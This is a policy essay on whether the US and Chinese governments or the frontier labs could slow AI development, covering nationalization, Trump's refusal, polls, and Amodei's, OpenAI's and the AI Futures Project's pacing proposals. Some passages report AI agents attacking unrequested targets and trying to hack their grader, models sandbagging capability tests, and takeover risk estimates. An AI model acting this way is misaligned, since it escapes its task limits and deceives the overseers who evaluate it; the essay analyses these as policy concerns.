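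Both Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect spying to change that. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, although outsiders have little way to check this. If officials believed it, they might require researchers to have security clearances, which would exclude many foreigners and slow the work. *AI 2027* expects losing these researchers to set the work back only somewhat, because AI would be doing most of the research by then.

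Export law is a stronger tool. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which slows Chinese labs but not American ones. A Biden rule of January 2025 would have extended controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration scrapped it that May. Even without that rule, the government used export controls against an American lab this June, leading Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cannot use export law to forbid a training run, but they might get much the same result by barring foreign nationals from an unreleased model at a lab that employs many of them.

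### Equity stakes and ownership

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) describes this as a closer precedent for Anthropic than the Manhattan Project. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the administration's market interventions as a single pattern, and a stake in a lab would fit it.

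The government is not known to own part of any frontier lab. Without grants to convert into shares, it would have to buy them or find another way to persuade a lab to issue them. The Intel stake came without a board seat, and a similar stake in a lab would give officials little say over training. It would also give the government a financial reason to want the lab to grow.

Outright government ownership of the labs would almost certainly need approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Severe regulation, such as a cap on compute, could lead to compensation claims too, according to *The Nationalization of AI Labs*. Courts would weigh the economic damage, investors'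 reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

A failing lab would be much cheaper to buy. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. The government would then take over just as private money for scaling was running out, so the pace would depend on its budget.

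### Whether a single project would be slower

Officials have less experience training frontier models than the labs do, and a takeover could drive away the labs' experienced staff. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. A government project might therefore be slow simply because it was badly run. But it could also combine the compute of several companies.

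Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it unclear which effect would be larger. A single project would end the race between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Extra bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas would slow it down. China might also try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

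Going faster at first could make it easier to slow down later. Suppose the leading American lab is six months ahead of China, and a government project that pools American labs' compute extends the lead to a year. The project could then spend several months on safety and still be ahead. But if China pooled its own labs' compute in response, the lead might shrink back to six months, with both countries now moving faster. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

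Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising frontier development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands. It also rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants AI for national security can get it through contracts, which is roughly what the Pentagon has done.

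### China's hold over its labs

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that the US and Chinese governments are both increasing their oversight, and treats full state control as a future possibility in each country. The Chinese government starts with more influence over its labs. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. A 2017 law obliges all organisations to help the intelligence services when asked. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops some of the country's leading models. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

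China's 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Chinese officials, like American ones, therefore have more formal say over release than over training. Several Chinese companies still compete to build the best models, rather than merging as *AI 2027* predicted. But if China's leaders decided to take control of frontier development, they could do so much faster than the US government, because no court or legislature is likely to stop them.

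## The view that governments will choose speed

Officials who controlled frontier AI might be less willing to slow it down than the people who run the labs. A government that stays ahead gains military power and tax revenue as well as commercial success, and it has no authority over the foreign governments it competes with. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American labs called for a slower pace, and the president refused.

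### What a government would give up by slowing down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the military argument for speed on 8 September. He said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" and America's large defence budget would fail to protect it, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. AI that finds software flaws can help an army attack an enemy's networks and protect its own. If AI also speeds up its own development, a country that falls behind may never catch up. This argument gets stronger if officials expect AI to become more powerful, but that should also make them more afraid of losing control of it.

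Governments also want the economic growth from AI. Trump calls AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Data centres bring construction work and investment, and governments tax the resulting profits, wages and capital gains. David Meier, an economist at the bank Julius Baer, thinks AI investment has also been important in supporting the dollar this year, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). Some of this income would continue during a slowdown because the labs would still have customers, but investors might spend less if they expected a long wait for better models.

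A slowdown could therefore lower share prices, which would affect many American households. A record one-third of US wealth depends on AI-linked shares, according to Axios. If those shares fell by 30%, the country would lose about a tenth of its wealth. On 14 September, two days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, American technology shares slumped because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. In October, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Bessent had played down the danger the AI boom poses to the wider economy. If he is right, the government could tolerate a fall in AI shares and would have less reason to avoid a slowdown.

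Officials who fear that a rival will not stop see these losses as pointless as well as painful. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of staying ahead by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 70%, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone by 3 points, from 2% to 5%. Racing is then worthwhile only if the government considers the catastrophe less than ten times as bad as the lead is good. Officials who think racing adds nothing to the risk will race even for a small advantage. Their choice therefore depends a good deal on whether they believe the labs' warnings.

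### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan described the country as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and made 103 recommendations for winning it, covering innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy, and security.

By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven of these recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Work continued on nine more, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public information. The completed recommendations mostly required an agency to publish or announce something.

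The administration has tried to remove legal obstacles. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that the federal government might challenge, and in January the Justice Department created a task force to fight such laws in court. Agencies also gave two data-centre projects access to a faster permitting process and selected federal land for others. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centre, no added electricity and no measurable cut in permitting times that it could credit to the plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for a programme to export American AI and had not publicly chosen any.

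The plan is good evidence of what the administration wants, but it probably explains little of why AI has developed so fast recently. Private companies were already building as fast as they could get chips and power. The government has helped mainly by declining to restrict them and by trying to stop the states from doing so.

### Trump's refusal

Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction two days before Amodei published his essay on pacing. On Sunday 13 September, reporters at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not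 materialise. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he also argued that winning would help with the risks and that AI would do much more good than harm.

On Monday Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone Trump called the warnings a hoax that served China and his political opponents, according to Raj's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (2026). He conceded that the government had to be prudent, "but that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry".

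Trump rejected a general slowdown but kept the freedom to intervene case by case. In his post he boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and he mentioned Amodei by name. The boast had some basis, since export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But the power to intervene is of little use against a danger that officials do not believe in or have not yet noticed.

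The White House also had trouble explaining why the labs would ask for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected that they wanted rules that would handicap newer competitors, according to The Straits Times. These explanations conflict, since the same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading labs and protect them. Sacks' explanation is more plausible, but the labs could profit from the rules and still be right about the danger.

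Huang was more careful than Trump. He called Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, courageous, and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. But he thought that predictions of disaster had no basis in science and that the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. He said labs worried about losing control could pause voluntarily. Huang knows the industry well, but a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and its shares fell 3.4% that day.

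On 16 September Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China, but officials can discuss risks without agreeing to slow down.

### What states did with earlier technologies

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios.

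The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left soon afterwards because he thought the reason for the work had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb ten weeks later.

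This case shows that a state can continue a project after the original reason for it is gone, because by then it has other uses for the technology and has spent heavily on it. However, the United States was still fighting Japan. The project is also weak evidence of how officials respond to a danger from the technology itself. Edward Teller had wondered in 1942 whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced most of his colleagues that it could not. No similar calculation can rule out a loss of control over AI.

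The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October a committee of scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build one, was told that they could, and ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The blogger Alberto sees today's labs as fearful, like Oppenheimer, and governments as fearless, like Truman.

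Truman may have been right about the Soviets. Their scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. But two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had proposed a mutual pledge not to develop the bomb, and Truman decided without finding out whether the Soviets would join. The case shows that a president who fears a rival may overrule technical experts, but not that a deal was impossible.

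States have also given up technologies. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. They also worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer states. An international ban followed in 1972, but it had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it.

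Nixon's decision shows that a great power can restrain itself even if its rival doesn't. But it doesn't show that a government would give up something it considers decisive, which is how Bessent sees AI. The Soviet programme also gives officials a reason to distrust promises they can't check.

Commercial rivalry has not always led governments to choose speed either. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner because of its cost, noise and possible environmental harm, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already flying theirs. Congress could end that project by withholding public money, but private investors pay for frontier AI, so Congress would have to restrict it, which is harder.

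Across these cases, what officials thought they would lose seems to matter more than whether they had a rival. If officials came to see more capable models as unreliable weapons rather than decisive ones, biological weapons would become a better precedent than the hydrogen bomb.

### Whether another government would choose differently

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor will make some of the decisions up to 2030. Leading Democrats disagree with Trump's approach. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, called for immediate action to slow development. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

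Politicians in opposition are not held responsible if their country loses its lead, though, and may become more cautious about slowing down once they are in office. The Biden administration made labs report their safety tests, but it also restricted chip exports to preserve America's advantage over China. Even Anthropic said through a spokesperson in December 2025 that it agreed with Trump on the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

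China's government also rejected a slowdown in September. A country without a frontier lab gives up little by favouring restraint, so its policy is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September, the pollster AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Most Americans already held it before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same overall result from February.

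Pollsters have also asked people to weigh caution against competition. A Fox News poll did so in December, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Pew Research Center (2026) later asked how much it mattered that America should lead. Reuters and Ipsos then asked people to weigh the two a week after Trump's refusal, when 69% of respondents had followed the news of the labs' call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

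| Date | Pollster | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fox News (Balara) | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
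| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center | How important it is that the US is the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all important |
| Four days to 20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Slowing down AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Same poll | Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
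| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC (Labow) | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64% too fast, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |

Few people would oppose "careful" or "responsible" development, so the larger majorities probably exaggerate support for a slowdown with serious drawbacks. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that when voters were asked in April about one such drawback, most still preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Yet a CBS News poll in mid-September found that most people also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Many voters seem to want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead, and only a slowdown that also bound China would reliably achieve both.

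Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats to do better than the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party.

### What the midterms changed

In November voters gave politicians a stronger reason to take notice. An NBC exit poll found that 56% considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

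*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the members of Congress who most strongly supported building data centres faster were the most likely to lose their seats. That may partly reflect heavy Republican losses rather than anger about AI. Many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and a politician could satisfy them by moving a data centre or making its owner pay more. Still, local opposition might slow AI by accident. Goldman Sachs warned of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

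Democrats can now investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. But they cannot override a veto on their own. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank therefore expects two years of confrontation and gridlock, according to The National. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer is more hopeful and predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. Analysts expect AI spending to remain strong next year, according to Revell (2026) in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

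### What a disaster might change

A visible disaster could change policy faster than an election, but governments may respond to the same disaster differently. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it suspended the oldest reactors within days, and that summer parliament voted to close all of Germany's reactors by the end of 2022. China paused approvals for new reactors, made the technology safer, resumed approvals the following year and went on to build many more.

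An AI disaster might have equally mixed effects. If an American lab's model caused it, the president would find it hard to keep calling the danger a hoax. But if a Chinese model crippled American banks or power stations, many officials would conclude that the United States had been too slow.

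## The view that only governments can slow the frontier

Many people in the labs want the government to slow all the companies together by law, which Trump has refused to do. They argue that competition stops any one company from slowing down much.

Suppose two labs are equally far ahead of everyone else, and both believe that if they keep racing there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the chance falls only to 8%, because the other will build much the same models a little later, and the lab that stopped loses most of its customers. If both stop, the chance falls to 2% and neither gains on the other. Each lab may sincerely want a rule that binds both and still refuse to stop alone. According to Axios, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

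The strength of this argument depends on how much one lab could reduce the risk by stopping alone. A lab so far ahead that it could cut the risk from 10% to 3% would have a good reason to stop. The rule also might not have to be a law, since the labs could agree on one themselves. But antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, and nobody could make an unwilling lab join it.

### The letter from lab employees

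The clearest sign that lab employees accept this argument is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but did not propose a law, a deadline or a level of capability at which to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development, which goes further than what they signed.

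Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, along with four of his co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The signers were a small minority of the labs' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz reproduced a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the one frontier lab conspicuously missing.

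OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN, Gold's employer.

The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but weak evidence that they want one now or think only a government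 could arrange it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Mowshowitz replied that vaguer wording had attracted more signatures from people who disagreed about the danger.

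### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and even tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

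He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers have far more to study in today's models. He believes one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

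Each of his three steps needs more parties to cooperate than the one before:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
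2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and called on governments to require them at other labs. The other two steps partly depend on the evaluators, because a lab has little reason to slow down in return for a promise it cannot check.

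### Five principles for a law

By 30 November Amodei had moved from calling for coordination to calling for legislation. In Part 2 he argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would cover only frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds some detail on what labs would have to disclose.

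| Principle | What a frontier lab would have to do | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | See sensitive details that the lab does not publish |
| Testing and auditing | Let an agency or licensed testers examine its models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control | Block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
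| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access close to an employee's | Require this of labs that have not volunteered |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later frontier models | Lengthen the wait |
| Pacing | Improve safety in step with capability | Set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safety improvements |

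The newest idea is a speed limit on using AI to build AI. Amodei accepts that labs will do this, but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement. He calls this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). To keep the process from running out of control, labs would wait two or three months before using a new model for AI research. People could study the new model during that time while older ones continued the research. Safety work would be exempt from the wait.

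The wait would probably delay progress by much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds itself up. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates depend on a single model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full. The wait might still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to catch a misaligned model before it helped to train the next one.

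If the rule covers only much more capable models, a lab could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better ones. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because a good deal of research makes models both safer and more capable.

The pacing principle would do more to close such gaps, but Amodei has left most of it for others to work out. He would rather limit capability than compute, but he doesn't suggest specific thresholds and wants a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to choose them.

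Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and labs to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can lead its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that it also leads them to race faster, and that the practices it is spreading are still badly inadequate.

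Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar and Amodei agree that labs need a law to restrain them, but disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how smart AI may become relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They worry that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each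 in a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman share Amodei's worry about competition. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they consider shared standards essential to keep more cautious developers from falling behind. They also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal leaves the labs to agree on the limits and names no role for government. Under the proposal, nobody could stop a lab that disagreed about whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI may still support government involvement. It had earlier backed an international body that could slow AI development (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*), and in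 July it offered to help the US government develop tools for pacing.

The statement is more specific than Amodei's essay about how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives each of those words a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. In general,

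perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) that came next. OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity changes over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and it allows precise comparisons between models if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words the same way. But language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, so perplexity doesn't measure how much smarter than people a model is. It also mainly reflects pretraining. Later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous models.

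OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

### Four ways to write the rule

In early August, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that a government could use to slow the frontier. The government would start with whichever rule is easiest to apply, then move towards rules that work better but take longer to prepare. Most of the rules rely on auditors with extensive access inside the labs.

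The easiest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a lab keeps to itself. The government could require labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and auditors would check that no chips were used for anything else. Labs could partly get around this by producing training data before the pause and using it afterwards. Their engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The group considers a pause a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under a better rule.

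The government could instead require labs to reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A lab might cheat by selling compute to a friendly company that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. The group would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Requiring labs to publish their safety results and most of the code would discourage them from labeling capabilities research as safety research, which an auditor would struggle to detect. A lab that mislabeled its work would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. But a lab that feared leaking secrets might not use its best methods in published work, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.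 It assumes that the full 25% share would still help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, so the real limit on capabilities work would be closer to 10% than to the 5% left over.

Officials would also need to test whether capability was rising more slowly. A lab could train its models to do badly on those tests, which is called sandbagging. Auditors could check for sandbagging by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

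Another rule would make labs wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research, compared with the two to three months Amodei proposes. The rule would slow labs most if AI began to improve very quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that this will happen should not mind the rule much, since they would expect it to have little effect. To enforce it, auditors would have to inspect what a new model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research. Labs could exploit any exception for safety work or testing, so the group would leave exceptions out if they made the rule too easy to evade.

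The group most favours a ceiling on risk, if a government could carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would combine their estimates and forbid labs to exceed, say, 1% a month. As an illustration, the group guesses that racing at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that with a ceiling, the United States might cut that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. If three labs each ran an independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

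That is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group thinks labs might find it very hard to keep the risk down to even 1% a month when AI is improving so quickly.

A risk ceiling rewards labs for reducing risk, which is what the government wants. A lab that caught a model trying to shape its successor could meet the ceiling by withdrawing that model or by using a less efficient design that people understand better, whereas a compute limit would only slow the lab down. But the ceiling is the easiest of the four rules to corrupt, because labs would press the assessors for low estimates and nobody could prove that an estimate was biased.

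The group wants strict limits to begin once labs would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all want the government to try out milder ones now.

### Regulatory capture and self-interest

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating labs that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

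This objection is stronger against audits and risk reports than against capability thresholds. Audits and reports cost about the same whatever a lab's size, so they are a heavier burden on a small lab trying to reach the frontier. A company like Argil would probably be exempt, because the law would cover only frontier developers. Capability thresholds would stop the leading lab first and give the others time to catch up, so Anthropic would have little reason to propose them if it wanted to protect its lead. Amodei also wants to let states add stricter rules and to keep labs liable for harm, whereas a company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for a single lenient federal law.

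Hot Air makes the more specific accusation that Anthropic would in effect control the organisations that would assess the labs, because Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement have such close financial and personal ties to them. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and they have funded much of the research on AI safety.) The accusation goes too far, given that METR publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports this year. But Anthropic invited METR in and decided what to redact. A law could reduce this problem by letting an agency choose the evaluators and collect their fees from all the labs.

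Anthropic's stock market listing made people more suspicious. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The company was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A leading company might want everyone to slow down so that it can keep its lead. Warnings about how powerful its models are may also help sell them.

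The timing fits this explanation only partly. Amodei published his first essay ten weeks before the listing, and technology shares slumped two days later, which does not help a company about to sell stock. He published the second 11 days after the listing. The shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That gave Amodei a reason to want good news, but a delay to the next model would not usually reassure investors.

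Support from employees of Anthropic's competitors is better evidence. Of the 1,095 signatories in the first evening's count, 549 worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would lose if a slowdown preserved Anthropic's lead. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the letter as one company's scheme, though they don't show that the signatories are right about the danger.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he thinks rules can change what companies find profitable. His argument therefore supports legislation written by someone other than Amodei, because he objects to letting the industry police itself.

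### Who would hold the power

A law that lets officials stop a training run gives them a power they could abuse. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei answers that officials could block a model only through a defined administrative process, but a government acting in bad faith could still delay a lab it disliked. The risk is real, since a federal court found in August that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements.

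The AI Futures Project's designs differ in how much discretion they give officials. A minimum share of compute for customers applies to every lab equally, and an outsider with access can check it by counting chips, so there is a fair chance of catching officials who take bribes to ignore cheating. A risk ceiling depends on judgment, so officials could more easily use it against a company they disliked. Legislators who distrust the government would have to accept a cruder rule, which would sometimes slow safe work or let dangerous work through.

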